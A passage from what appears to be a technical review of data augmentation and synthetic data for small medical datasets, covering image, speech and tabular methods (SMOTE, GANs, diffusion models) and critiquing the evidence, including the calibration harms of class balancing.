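The designed set raised the Dice score by 1.9 points within a dataset, but by less than 0.1 on a new group. These averages cover different datasets, but on the three datasets that both experiments used, the gain within a dataset was still about 1.4 points. The results for outline error were more favourable, with a drop of about 12% for both sets. Augmentation seems to have prevented some large mistakes at the edges without changing the overlap much.

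On average, adding changes to brightness, noise and contrast worked no better than rotations and flips alone, although one would expect these changes to help with new cameras. Compared with no augmentation, the designed set lowered the cup score by 1.5 points on one group and raised it by 2.6 on another. Zhao and colleagues used a single random seed, so differences of this size may not recur. Their model also relied on a frozen network whose pretraining on 904,170 retinal photographs may already have made it less sensitive to differences between cameras. A network trained from scratch might gain more.

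Ríos-Urrego, Ruiz-Romero and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison for speech in *On the Suitability of Data Augmentation Techniques to Improve Parkinson's Disease Detection*. They trained a network on 50 patients and 50 controls, matched by age, sex and education, who repeated syllables such as "pa-ta-ka" in a soundproof booth. They tried seven transformations: added noise, shifts in time, two kinds of masking, and three ways of mixing parts of different recordings. They then tested the best configurations on another 20 patients and 20 controls, recorded in uncontrolled conditions.

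Augmentation raised accuracy by up to three percentage points within the first dataset, but the improvement did not consistently carry over to the second. The choice of transformations could explain this, because moving from a booth to an ordinary room changes the reverberation and usually the microphone, and only the added noise imitated any part of that change. With 40 speakers, three percentage points is about one person. The results are no reason to expect a benefit in new conditions, but the external test was too small to rule out a modest one.

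*CoSTA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that adding noise, shifting pitch and stretching time mostly distort existing recordings and do not model signs of Alzheimer's disease such as unnatural pauses. Citing an earlier study, it adds that applying such changes indiscriminately may even worsen detection.

Adding noise has clearer benefits when the model's task is to remove noise. In *Data Augmentation for Pathological Speech Enhancement*, Hou, Hermann and Kodrasi (2026) trained models to clean up recordings of people with speech disorders. Noise augmentation gave the largest and most reliable gains, while transforming the voice helped moderately. Such a model will meet many kinds of noise, so varying the noise in training follows the rule. The result doesn't show that adding noise helps a model recognise a disease.

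### Pasting the artefact into both classes

A developer can add an artefact at random to images that lack it, instead of removing it from those that have it. In AI research on skin lesions, the usual examples are rulers and the dark frames that some cameras leave around an image. In *Targeted Data Augmentation for Improving Model Robustness*, Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2025) used this method on a public collection of more than 33,000 images. In a labelled sample of about 2,000 benign and 2,000 malignant lesions, they found frames in 5% of the benign images and 26% of the malignant ones.

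In that sample, 83% of images with a frame are malignant. If a developer pastes a frame onto each image with a probability of 0.5, regardless of diagnosis, about 63% of malignant images and 53% of benign images will have frames. An image with a frame is then malignant 55% of the time, so the frame has lost most of its value as a cue. An image without a frame is still malignant 44% of the time, because the same share of frameless images in each class gains a frame. Pasting a frame onto every image would eliminate this remaining cue, but the model would then never train on an image without a frame.

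Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues measured how much a trained network relied on an artefact by pasting it onto every test image and counting how many predictions changed. They used different frames for training and testing so that a network could not memorise them. The table compares ordinary training with training with an insertion probability of 0.5, for two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. All figures are percentages, with ordinary training first.

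| Network and artefact | Predictions that changed | F1, unaltered images | F1, artefact on every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, frame | 25.6 → 0.7 | 88.2 → 88.2 | 51.9 → 87.1 |
| EfficientNet, frame | 6.7 → 4.1 | 86.6 → 79.1 | 73.8 → 73.2 |
| Vision transformer, frame | 66.6 → 2.1 | 88.9 → 90.2 | 32.2 → 86.9 |
| DenseNet, ruler | 1.9 → 1.2 | 89.6 → 88.9 | 84.8 → 88.6 |
| EfficientNet, ruler | 2.3 → 2.1 | 87.9 → 89.0 | 76.7 → 81.6 |
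| Vision transformer, ruler | 2.5 → 0.5 | 88.9 → 80.3 | 87.5 → 80.2 |

For frames, the method worked extremely well with two of the three networks. Without it, pasting a frame onto an image changed two-thirds of the transformer's predictions, all from benign to malignant. The paper calls the increase in errors negligible, but not all of its results fit that description. EfficientNet lost 7.5 points of F1 on unaltered images after training with frames and gained nothing on framed ones. The transformer lost 8.6 points after training with rulers, although rulers had hardly affected its F1 before. At a frame probability of 1, EfficientNet's F1 on unaltered images fell to 73.0. The networks trained for only five epochs, or passes through the data, so some of these changes may be chance differences between training runs. A developer should still check performance on unaltered images before adopting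 the method.

Rulers appeared in 29% of the malignant images in the labelled sample and 21% of the benign ones, yet pasting a ruler onto an image mostly changed predictions from malignant to benign. The sample included images from an older collection, which may explain the mismatch. Counting artefacts can therefore help identify which ones to test, but it doesn't predict how they will affect a model's predictions.

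These tests measure the model's sensitivity to pasted frames and rulers. Images from a clinic with another camera may also differ in colour, sharpness and magnification, so only an external test can show whether the model works better there.

### Losses hidden by the average

A transformation can improve average accuracy and still make the model worse at recognising some classes. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, demonstrated this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained networks with random crops as small as 8% of the image and averaged results over 20 runs. Stronger cropping raised overall accuracy, but accuracy on barn spiders fell from 68% to 46% and on academic gowns from 62% to 40%.

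They explain that the same crop can leave the label correct for one class and make it wrong for another. In medicine, a crop from a scan of widespread pneumonia will probably still show pneumonia, but a crop from a scan with one small nodule may show only healthy lung. The second crop is still labelled "nodule", so the model learns to predict nodules where there are none.

That can't be the whole explanation, because weight decay also harmed some classes, and it penalises large weights without altering the images. The harm can also carry over from pretraining. Balestriero and colleagues froze a network pretrained on ImageNet and used it to classify plant and animal species. Adding random crops during pretraining reduced accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%. A medical developer who starts from a pretrained network may inherit a similar weakness without having chosen the transformations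 that caused it.

Later work found that faulty labels had exaggerated the problem. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, repeated the experiment with improved labels that allow several correct answers for one photograph. The number of classes that lost more than four points fell from 83 to 37. With the new labels, the strongest cropping gave the best accuracy for barn spiders, so ambiguous labels largely explain the most famous example.

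Kirichenko and colleagues traced much of the remaining harm to classes that cropping makes more alike. A tight crop of a car can look like a typical photograph of a wheel, but its label is still "car". The network then starts to classify wheels as cars, which lowers accuracy on wheels. The misleading samples come from the car photographs, so changing the augmentation of the wheel photographs would not help. When the researchers adjusted the augmentation of the classes that attracted the false predictions, accuracy on the affected classes rose by 2.5%. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) reports that mixing images also affects classes unevenly. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) presents a training method that narrowed the resulting gaps between classes on five datasets.

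The class-specific remedy is risky for a diagnosis with two possible answers. If only the nodule scans get gentler crops, the degree of magnification becomes a clue to the label, just as noise added to only one class does. With a small dataset, it is safer to use gentler crops for all scans, or to keep the nodule inside every crop and crop healthy scans at the same sizes and positions. Developers should also compare accuracy for each class and disease subtype with and without augmentation. But if a subtype has only ten test patients, a fall from eight correct to six could easily be chance.

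### One shortcut in place of another

Datasets often contain several artefacts, and weakening one can increase a model's reliance on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset to study this. Each image shows a car with another object beside it, and the task is to tell city cars from country cars. In the training images, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time. City cars usually appeared on a street with an object such as a fire hydrant, and country cars on a rural road with an object such as a cow.

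The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost when one or both cues pointed to the wrong type of car. CutMix is a standard augmentation that pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. CF+F is a targeted augmentation that modifies the misleading cues.

| Training | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special augmentation | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
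| CutMix | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| CF+F | 16.0 | none | 19.4 |

CutMix reduced the network's reliance on the object and nearly tripled the drop in score caused by a misleading background. A plausible reason is that the background fills much of the image, which makes it useful for predicting labels that depend on area. On images with the usual combinations, CutMix still scored 96.6%, only one point below ordinary training, so a random held-out test would have revealed almost none of the problem. One of the methods Ríos-Urrego and colleagues tried on speech similarly pastes patches between spectrograms.

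The evidence against targeted augmentation is weaker. Li and colleagues count CF+F as another case of amplification, but the accuracy loss from a wrong background rose by only 0.7 points, and the loss when both cues were wrong fell by 50 points.

They also examined a real shortcut in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cardboard boxes have a watermark. Randomly adding watermarks during training cut a network's accuracy loss on watermarked photographs from 25.4 points to 5.8 but hardly changed its reliance on backgrounds. Augmentation aimed at texture increased the benefit of a watermark for recognising boxes from 30 points to 36, a difference of only three photographs because ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per category.

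Li and colleagues propose training a separate final layer for each augmentation, on top of a shared network. Another small classifier estimates which kind of change an image contains and weights the layers accordingly. On the car images, this reduced the loss with both cues wrong to 5.9 points. The method needs a suitable augmentation for every shortcut, so it can only address shortcuts that someone has already identified.

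In the running example, the clinic and the phone users' homes probably differ in echo as well as in microphone. If a developer varies only the microphone, a network may learn to rely on the echo, which is just as closely correlated with the diagnosis. Varying both at random, independently of each other and of the diagnosis, leaves the network fewer such shortcuts. The developer can then test the model as Li and colleagues did, by changing the microphone alone, the echo alone, and both together in recordings of the same people. The developer can't use the ten exceptional speakers for this test, because those who used the clinic microphone were also in the clinic's room.

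## Oversample or generate table records

Developers usually enlarge a table of clinical records by copying rows, interpolating between them or drawing new rows from a generator, because a table has no equivalent of rotating an image or adding an echo to a recording. They often do this to balance the classes. If 20 of 200 patients have a disease, a model can be right 90% of the time by predicting that nobody has it. Many developers therefore add records of ill patients until the two classes are the same size. Others add records of both classes to have more data.

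### Copying patients and interpolating between them

Random oversampling draws records from the rarer class with replacement and adds them to the training set until both classes are the same size. With 20 ill and 180 healthy patients, it adds 160 copies, so each ill patient appears nine times on average. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues tested oversampling in *SMOTE* (2002) on mammogram data with 260 abnormal and 10,923 normal samples. A decision tree trained on many copies grew large because its boundaries tightened around the same few cases. Trees trained on interpolated samples stayed smaller and recognised more of the abnormal cases.

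SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) creates these interpolated samples as follows.

1. Choose a patient *x*ᵢ from the rarer class.
2. Find the patient's nearest neighbours in the same class, usually five. The features need a common scale first, or the one with the largest numbers will decide who counts as near.
3. Pick one of the neighbours, *x*ⱼ, and a number *λ* between 0 and 1, both at random.
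4. Add the record *x̃* = *x*ᵢ + *λ*(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ), with the label of the rarer class.
5. Repeat until the class is large enough.

The table shows an invented example with *λ* = 0.6.

| Feature | Patient *x*ᵢ | Patient *x*ⱼ | New record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 60 | 70 | 66 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 150 | 130 | 138 |
| Creatinine (µmol/l) | 110 | 160 | 140 |
| Sex (0 = female, 1 = male) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
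| Pregnancies | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |

The age, blood pressure and creatinine are plausible, but rounding the other two values gives a male patient with one pregnancy. SMOTE-NC, a version for mixed numeric and categorical data, uses the most common category among the neighbours instead of averaging the codes. It still fills in each feature separately, so it can produce the same contradiction.

SMOTE can also create contradictions that are harder to see. If it interpolates halfway between a patient of 1.60 m and 90 kg and one of 1.90 m and 70 kg, the new record will have a height of 1.75 m and a weight of 80 kg. If the table also has a column for body mass index, the new record's value will be 27.3, the average of the two patients' values, although its height and weight give 26.1. Because every interpolated record belongs to the rarer class, a model may learn to treat such mismatches as signs of disease.

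This may explain one result in *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026). On survey data about undiagnosed diabetes, with categorical variables such as ethnicity and smoking, SMOTE reduced the AUC of an automated combination of models from 0.84 to 0.73. Adding plain copies of existing records reduced it only to 0.82.

SMOTE also makes the rarer class look more uniform than it is. A point placed at random between two randomly chosen patients would have (1 − *λ*)² + *λ*² times the variance of the real data, which averages two-thirds. With hundreds of features, a patient's nearest neighbour is hardly nearer than anyone else, so the actual loss of variance can come close to one-third. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, cite experiments on high-dimensional data in which SMOTE reduced variability and did little to correct most classifiers'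 bias towards the common class. They also estimate that 37% of published applications mistakenly oversample before the split.

### Generators for tables

A generator models the whole table instead of interpolating between pairs of patients. Sequential decision trees fill in one column at a time, predicting each from the columns before it. A Bayesian network first learns which variables depend on which, then draws each value based on the variables it depends on. CTGAN is a GAN adapted to rare categories and irregular distributions. TVAE, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress records into a few numbers and turn such numbers back into records. Developers can also rewrite each row as a sentence, such as "age is 63, sex is female", and fine-tune a language model to write more of them.

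### Gains on samples from 13 large datasets

Liu, El Kababji and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting small tabular health data for training prognostic ensemble machine learning models*, tested the first four of these generators by simulating small studies. They took 13 datasets of about 250,000 to 4 million records, including hospital discharges and insurance claims, and set aside 30% of each for testing. From the rest they drew one random sample at each of 40 sizes, from 20 to 50,000 records. They trained each generator on each sample, added between about seven and a million generated records, and then trained boosted trees, which are many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones.

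Augmentation raised the AUC mainly in small and medium-sized samples, sometimes by more than 0.1. The largest sample with a noticeable gain had about 650 records in a simple dataset of insurance claims and about 3,000 in a more complex dataset of drug side effects.

In a regression on all the combinations of dataset, sample size and generator, two factors significantly predicted a gain. The odds of any improvement were 80% lower when the AUC without augmentation was one standard deviation higher, and 61% higher when the number of categories in the variables was one standard deviation higher. Smaller samples and more balanced outcomes also seemed to favour augmentation, but neither effect was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues suggest that the regression missed the effect of sample size because it assumed a linear relationship.

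Adding too many generated records lowered the AUC. With 50 real records and 10,000 generated ones, real patients make up 0.5% of the training set, so the model learns mostly from the generator's output, including its mistakes. The best number of generated records varied by dataset, and no generator was consistently the best.

Liu and colleagues then augmented seven real datasets of 92 to 700 records. The AUC rose in all seven, by 0.03 to 0.22, with an average of 0.095. These gains are probably too high, because the researchers tried four generators with many different amounts of data and reported the best combination's score on the same test folds they had used to choose it. If they made 120 attempts, none of which really helped, and chance alone changed each AUC independently with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best attempt would still appear to raise the AUC by about 0.075. Their *p*-value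 of 0.0078 does not rule this out, because the test gives that value (1/128) whenever all seven datasets improve, which is likely when researchers choose the best of so many attempts.

They also enlarged the seven datasets with plain copies of real records, which raised the AUC by only 0.03 on average. They conclude that generated records help because they are more diverse than copies. However, they tried only one amount of copying per dataset, the amount that had worked best for generated records. In two of the datasets, the generated records were less diverse than the copies by the researchers' own measure, yet the AUC rose by 0.06 and 0.11.

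### More records, the same patients

In *An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data* (Huet-Dastarac, Dankar and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers used the 13 large datasets again, this time with samples of 50 and 350 records. They chose the amount of augmentation on 10,000 validation records and measured the result on another 10,000. This avoids the earlier bias, though no small study has that many records to spare. They added three pretrained language models to the four generators and tested a second classifier, TabPFN. This is a network pretrained on artificial tables that takes a new training table as input and classifies further records without more training.

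Adding records from the language models raised the AUC of boosted trees by 0.076 for samples of 50 and by 0.008 for samples of 350. TabPFN gained 0.009 and 0.001, neither of which was statistically significant. With both classifiers augmented, TabPFN's AUC was higher by 0.032 and 0.015. Subtracting TabPFN's own gains shows that, without any added records, it still beat the augmented boosted trees by about 0.022 and 0.014. For these datasets, switching to TabPFN improved AUC more than augmenting boosted trees did.

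Huet-Dastarac and colleagues found that adding plain copies of existing records improved TabPFN about as much as the best generator did. They conclude that augmentation helps mainly by enlarging the sample, not by adding novel records. The evidence for this is thin because they made the comparison only for TabPFN, whose AUC had hardly improved, and not for boosted trees, which had improved substantially.

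Copying 50 patients ten times gives 500 records but no information about a 51st patient. If it improves a model, it must do so by changing how the software trains. Many models minimise the sum of the losses plus a penalty on large weights, Σ*L*ᵢ + *α*‖*w*‖². With ten copies of each patient, this becomes

10 Σ*L*ᵢ + *α*‖*w*‖² = 10 (Σ*L*ᵢ + (*α*/10)‖*w*‖²)

which has the same solution as the original data with a tenth of the penalty. A developer could get the same result by changing *α*.

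Boosted trees have a similar setting. LightGBM, which both studies used, requires at least 20 records at the end of each branch by default, so a tree trained on 50 records can make only one split. With ten copies of each record, two patients are enough to meet that minimum, and the tree can make many splits. Both studies tuned LightGBM's settings, so this may not explain their results, but it is a reason to tune the model before attributing any improvement to a generator.

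### Studies that found no benefit

*Evaluating Synthetic Data Augmentation to Correct for Data Imbalance* (Wahler, Kaabachi and colleagues, 2024) compared generators with simpler ways of balancing the classes on four clinical datasets of 130 to 2,969 records, in which 22% to 38% of patients belonged to the rarer class. The researchers enlarged that class by random oversampling, SMOTE or one of four generators, trained logistic regression and random forests, and measured F1 over 50 random splits. No generator was significantly better than the best simple method. On the colon cancer data, random oversampling with logistic regression beat every generator.

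One generator did raise F1 compared with no augmentation in the smallest dataset, which had about 29 patients in the rarer class. But F1 depends on the threshold for calling a patient ill, and balancing the classes has much the same effect as lowering that threshold. The model may therefore have become no better at telling ill patients from healthy ones.

In *High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million-Patient Diabetes Cohort*, Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on records from 80% of a cohort of 908,673 people in Andalusia. A model trained only on the generated patients predicted who would develop chronic kidney disease with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.73 for one trained on real patients. Training on both gave practically the same result as training on real patients alone.

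The generator also made errors that more data had not fixed. About 8% of its synthetic patients lacked a diabetes diagnosis, which every real patient had, and the researchers had to discard them. It also reproduced the frequency of diagnoses much less accurately for conditions affecting fewer than 5% of patients. A generator may therefore be least reliable for the rare patients a developer most wants to add.

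| Study | Real records | Compared with | Effect of generated records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, seven datasets | 92–700 | No augmentation | AUC +0.095, probably inflated |
| Huet-Dastarac and colleagues, boosted trees | 50 | No augmentation | AUC +0.076 |
| Huet-Dastarac and colleagues, boosted trees | 350 | No augmentation | AUC +0.008 |
| Huet-Dastarac and colleagues, TabPFN | 50 and 350 | Plain copies | No significant difference |
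| Wahler and colleagues | 130–2,969 | Best of random oversampling and SMOTE | No significant gain in F1 |
| Ortuño and colleagues | 908,673 | No augmentation | No gain in AUC |

Dataset size is enough to explain the Andalusian result. The gain from augmentation cannot exceed the model's excess risk, which is very small with some 700,000 training patients. The researchers call this data saturation. A low baseline, such as their AUC of 0.73, does not always leave room for improvement, because age, sex and past diagnoses may not predict kidney disease any better.

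Dataset size explains less of Wahler and colleagues' result, because their smallest datasets fall in the range where others found gains. Their stricter comparison with plain copies probably matters more, since generated records have to add something that copying does not. The studies also differ in their models and measures, and Wahler and colleagues generated records only for the rarer class. Settling the question for boosted trees would require comparing generators with plain copies on samples of 50 to 350 patients, and tuning both equally.

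### Why balancing distorts predicted risks

Balancing the classes changes the risk of disease in the training data. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) measured the consequences using data from 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant. They trained logistic regression models on the original data and on versions balanced by discarding benign cases, copying malignant ones or applying SMOTE. All the models had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.80, but those trained on balanced data greatly overestimated the risk of cancer.

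Balancing seemed to help at the usual threshold of 50%. The model trained on the original data detected only 31% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96% of the benign tumours. Balancing changed these figures to roughly 70% and 75%, but lowering the original model's threshold to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training set, had about the same effect. In a benchmark by Intharah and colleagues, SMOTE similarly beat no resampling in 83.5% of comparisons by a measure that depends on the threshold, but in only 49.7% by AUC.

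The damage extends beyond logistic regression. Andersen and colleagues tested balancing on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients, using models that included boosted trees, neural networks and TabPFN. Balancing did not systematically improve AUC, and it generally worsened calibration. In one dataset, 7.4% of sepsis patients died in hospital. Copying records from the rarer class raised the mean squared error of the predicted risks from 0.067 to 0.225. Predicting a 7.4% risk for every patient would have given an error of 0.069.

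### From 50% prevalence to 5%

Suppose a developer balances a training set to 50% ill, and a clinic uses the model where 5% of people are ill. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient is ill are the odds before the test multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the patient's results are among ill people than among healthy ones. Copying ill patients changes the first factor and leaves the second alone. If *p* is the predicted risk, *τ* the prevalence in training and *π* the prevalence in the clinic, the corrected risk *p*′ follows from

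*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × [*π*/(1 − *π*)] / [*τ*/(1 − *τ*)]

Here *τ* = 0.5 and *π* = 0.05, so the last factor is (0.05/0.95)/1 = 1/19.

| Predicted risk | Predicted odds | Odds divided by 19 | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.053 | 5% |
| 80% | 4 | 0.21 | 17% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.47 | 32% |
| 95% | 19 | 1 | 50% |

The correction doesn't affect the AUC, but it changes who gets treated. A clinic that treats anyone with a risk of at least 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. With the uncorrected predictions, it would treat people whose real risk is only 0.6%.

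The formula agrees well with the ovarian cancer results. Raising the share of cases from 19.2% to 50% should increase the predicted log-odds by ln(0.808/0.192) = 1.44, and the models overestimated them by 1.32 to 1.50. The formula is less reliable for SMOTE, which also changes the likelihood ratio. In the diabetes survey, where 4% of people were ill, the formula predicts an excess of 3.18. Boosted trees had an excess of 3.27 when trained on copies but only 1.81 with SMOTE, so correcting the SMOTE model with the formula would have made its predicted risks much too low.

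Van den Goorbergh and colleagues instead estimated the shift from the original, unbalanced training data. The shift corrected the average predicted risk in their simulations, but predictions after SMOTE were often too extreme, which a single shift can't correct. Leaving the classes unbalanced and choosing a suitable threshold avoids the problem.

Researchers can also balance a dataset through recruitment, as with the 50 patients and 50 controls in the running example. Predictions from a model trained on such data need the same correction. The formula assumes that ill and healthy people in the clinic resemble those in the training data. This assumption fails for the microphone rule, because in the clinic the microphone is no longer related to the diagnosis. The rule gave every visitor a risk of 90% in a clinic where 20% were ill. Correcting for prevalence lowers this to 69%, which is still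 more than three times the true figure.

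## Decide whether to generate images or sounds

Ordinary transformations of images and recordings, such as flips, crops and added noise, take almost no computing time. *GAN-Based Data Augmentation and Anonymization for Skin-Lesion Analysis* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2021) reports that training StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, can take up to a month on a graphics processor. Training a generator is therefore worthwhile only if its samples add something that ordinary transformations do not.

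### How the generators work, and how they fail on small data

A GAN's generator *G* turns random noise *z* into an image, and its discriminator *D* estimates the probability that an image is real. Training searches for

min_G max_D E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

The discriminator raises this quantity by giving real images *x* high probabilities and generated images low ones. The generator lowers it by producing images that the discriminator rates as real. Lesmes-Leon, Dengel and Ahmed (2025) explain in *Systematic review of generative adversarial networks (GANs) in cell microscopy* that, in the ideal case, the discriminator ends up giving every image a probability of 0.5.

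With only 50 scans, a GAN's discriminator can memorise them. It then rates every other image, good or bad, as unlikely to be real, so the generator gets no useful signal about what to improve. *Using Synthetic Images to Augment Small Medical Image Datasets* (Vu, Nyholm and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of StyleGAN2 that counters this by augmenting the images the discriminator sees.

GANs also tend to leave out part of the variety in the data, a failure called mode collapse. The generator affects only the second term of the formula, an average over its own images, and that term doesn't directly penalise it for never producing a rare form of a disease. If 5 of 50 patients have the rare form and a developer adds 450 generated patients without it, its share of the training set falls from 10% to 1%.

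A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each image into a short list of numbers, rebuilds it from that list, and makes new images by decoding random lists. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *β* · KL

where *x̂* is the rebuilt image and the KL term keeps the lists close to a standard normal distribution, so that random lists decode into plausible images. The squared error causes blur. If a pixel at the edge of a tumour could equally well be black (0) or white (1) given the list, guessing either value has an expected squared error of 0.5, while a grey of 0.5 has an error of only 0.25. In a sound, a crackle that could come at either of two moments turns into two faint crackles. *Structure-Preserving Medical Image Generation from a Latent Graph Representation* (2025) names blur as the reason that VAEs on their own have not worked well for augmenting medical images.

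To train a diffusion model, the software mixes a real image *x* with Gaussian noise *ε*,

*x*_t = √*a*_t · *x* + √(1 − *a*_t) · *ε*

where *a*_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number *t* rises, and the network learns to predict *ε*. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. McShannon, Mella and Dietrich (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Medical Audio Classification*, used 1,000 noise steps on spectrograms of coughs. With their settings, about 0.6% of the original's amplitude is left after the last step.

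The typical failure of a diffusion model on small data is copying. If the network fitted its training set perfectly, its best estimate of the clean image behind *x*_t would be a weighted average of the training images, with weights

*w*ᵢ ∝ exp(−‖*x*_t − √*a*_t · *x*ᵢ‖² / (2(1 − *a*_t)))

As the last of the noise disappears, 1 − *a*_t approaches zero and nearly all the weight falls on a single training image. A perfectly trained diffusion model would therefore reproduce only its training images. Real networks generate new images only because they don't fit the training data perfectly, and a large network trained for a long time on 50 scans will come much closer to a perfect fit than one trained on 50,000.

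Any generator can show any of these failures. Vu and colleagues describe the brain scans they generated with GANs as blotchy and blurry when enlarged.

### What 160 studies report

Folguera-Profitós and colleagues' review of generated medical images, published in JMIR AI in October 2026, provides the broadest evidence. It covers 160 studies from January 2020 to September 2025. The table shows the median change in each measure when researchers added generated images to real ones.

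| Measure | Median change |
|---|---|
| Precision | +7.8% |
| Recall | +5.3% |
| Accuracy | +4.3% |
| AUC | +4.0% |
| Dice | +1.2% |

Replacing all the real images with synthetic ones usually made models worse. For segmentation, the task of outlining an organ or tumour, the median loss in Dice score was 10.2%.

Several things suggest that these medians overstate the benefit. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues judged only 60 of the studies (38%) to have a low overall risk of bias. Many studies reported their statistics incompletely, so the reviewers summarised the results descriptively. Researchers whose generated images had no effect are also less likely to publish. Bissoto and colleagues reviewed 18 earlier papers and list a figure for the effect of GAN augmentation for 17 of them, only one of which includes a drop in performance.

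Bissoto and colleagues also found four flaws in how some of those papers compared models:

- The researchers chose settings for the augmented model on the test set.
- They tuned the augmented model more thoroughly than the baseline.
- They gave the baseline outdated training, for example without good ordinary augmentation.
- They trained each model once, or did not report how much the results varied.

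All but the last favour the augmented model directly. The last can make a lucky run look like an improvement, as with the table generators. With the same chance variation of 0.03 in AUC, if every team published the best of four independent versions, useless images would produce a median reported gain of 0.03. With ten versions, it would be 0.045. The review's median gain in AUC is about the same size.

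### The strongest successes

In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models for three tasks: finding cancer in lymph-node slides, detecting five conditions on chest X-rays, and recognising skin diseases. Each model received the diagnosis as an input and, in some experiments, also the hospital or a demographic attribute such as sex. The researchers could then generate, for example, an X-ray of a woman with fluid in the lungs. They sampled demographic groups equally often, kept the original frequency of each diagnosis, and trained classifiers on real and generated images together.

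For the slides, Ktena and colleagues used Camelyon17, with 455,954 labelled images and 1.8 million unlabelled ones from three hospitals. Accuracy at a hospital absent from training rose by 7.7 percentage points over a classifier trained without augmentation. The best version also varied the colours of the generated images, so the gain cannot all be attributed to the generator. Gao and colleagues found that colour changes alone can help greatly on Camelyon17. Tests at the three training hospitals give a fairer comparison. For these, Ktena and colleagues cut the labelled images from two of the hospitals to 1,000 or 100. Adding generated images beat both ordinary training and colour changes, and it narrowed the accuracy gap between hospitals.

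For the X-rays, the generator and the classifier were trained on 201,055 images from one public collection, CheXpert, and the classifier was tested on 17,723 from another. AUC rose by 5.2%, and the gap between demographic groups shrank by 44.6%. On skin images from new settings, sensitivity to high-risk conditions rose by 63.5%.

The method can use unlabelled images from any hospital, and Kulynych and colleagues credit such outside images for the gains. That explanation does not fit the slide or X-ray experiments, because the unlabelled slides came from the three training hospitals and the X-ray generator was trained on the same collection as the classifier. The X-ray gains more likely came from regularisation and from sampling demographic groups equally. A generator trained on only a few dozen patients is unlikely to produce the same result, because their images would contain far less of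 the variety within each group than the 201,055 X-rays used here.

The bone-scan study by Haberl and colleagues is closer to a small clinic's situation. They trained the generator, a StyleGAN2, on scans from the 9,170 patients in Vienna. They trained the classifier on 181 patients in Brescia, only 11 of whom had signs of bone metastases. Without generated scans, the classifier performed close to chance, with AUCs between 0.44 and 0.63 in Brescia and the four other test groups.

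Adding one generated scan for every real one raised the AUC by 0.12 on average, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.82). Adding 50 for every real one raised the mean AUC by 0.33, from 0.54 to about 0.87. The improvement was consistent across the sites outside Vienna, which used various scanners and tracers.

The information came from Vienna, where 1,055 patients had signs of metastases, almost 100 times as many as in Brescia. Classifiers trained on generated scans alone did about as well as those trained on the mixture, so the 181 real patients contributed little. The result shows that a generator can transfer knowledge from one hospital to another without anyone sharing patients' scans. It gives little indication of what Brescia could have achieved with a generator trained on its own 11 cases.

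A hospital may be able to transfer that knowledge more simply by sharing a classifier instead of a generator. Haberl and colleagues already trained a classifier on the Vienna patients to remove mislabelled scans, keeping a generated scan only if the classifier agreed with its label. The natural comparison would be to test this classifier directly on patients from the other sites.

The same study also tested detection of cardiac amyloidosis, in which protein deposits stiffen the heart. The Brescia data included 68 patients with the condition. Baseline AUCs were already 0.90 in Brescia and 0.97 and 0.98 elsewhere, and generated scans raised them by 0.05 on average, close to the maximum possible increase.

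GAN-generated lesions improved a model that detects multiple sclerosis lesions on brain MRI in a study by Brugnara and colleagues, described in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025). In an external test, the generated lesions raised the AUC from 0.836 to 0.933, close to the 0.95 on patients from the original source. Suleman and colleagues rated the risk of bias in patient selection as unclear because the study gave few details about its sampling. This is the only one of the six studies in their review that supports the review's broader conclusion that GANs help models generalise.

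### The weak and null results

Bissoto and colleagues first aimed to get the best possible performance from GAN augmentation for detecting melanoma. Their early results were mostly noise, so they designed a larger experiment to test whether it helped at all. They used four types of GAN and 14,805 real images taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying device for examining skin. The number of generated images they added ranged from a quarter of the number of real images to an equal number. They repeated every experiment ten times and trained all the models with strong ordinary augmentation.

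On three test sets of dermatoscope images, no version clearly beat the baseline, and adding more generated images tended to lower the AUC. The other two test sets contained ordinary clinical photographs, which differ considerably from the training images. Most versions significantly improved the AUC on one of these sets, but not on the other. Perhaps the coarser detail of generated images made the classifier depend less on fine patterns that only a dermatoscope shows, though this would not explain why the AUC improved on only one set of photographs.

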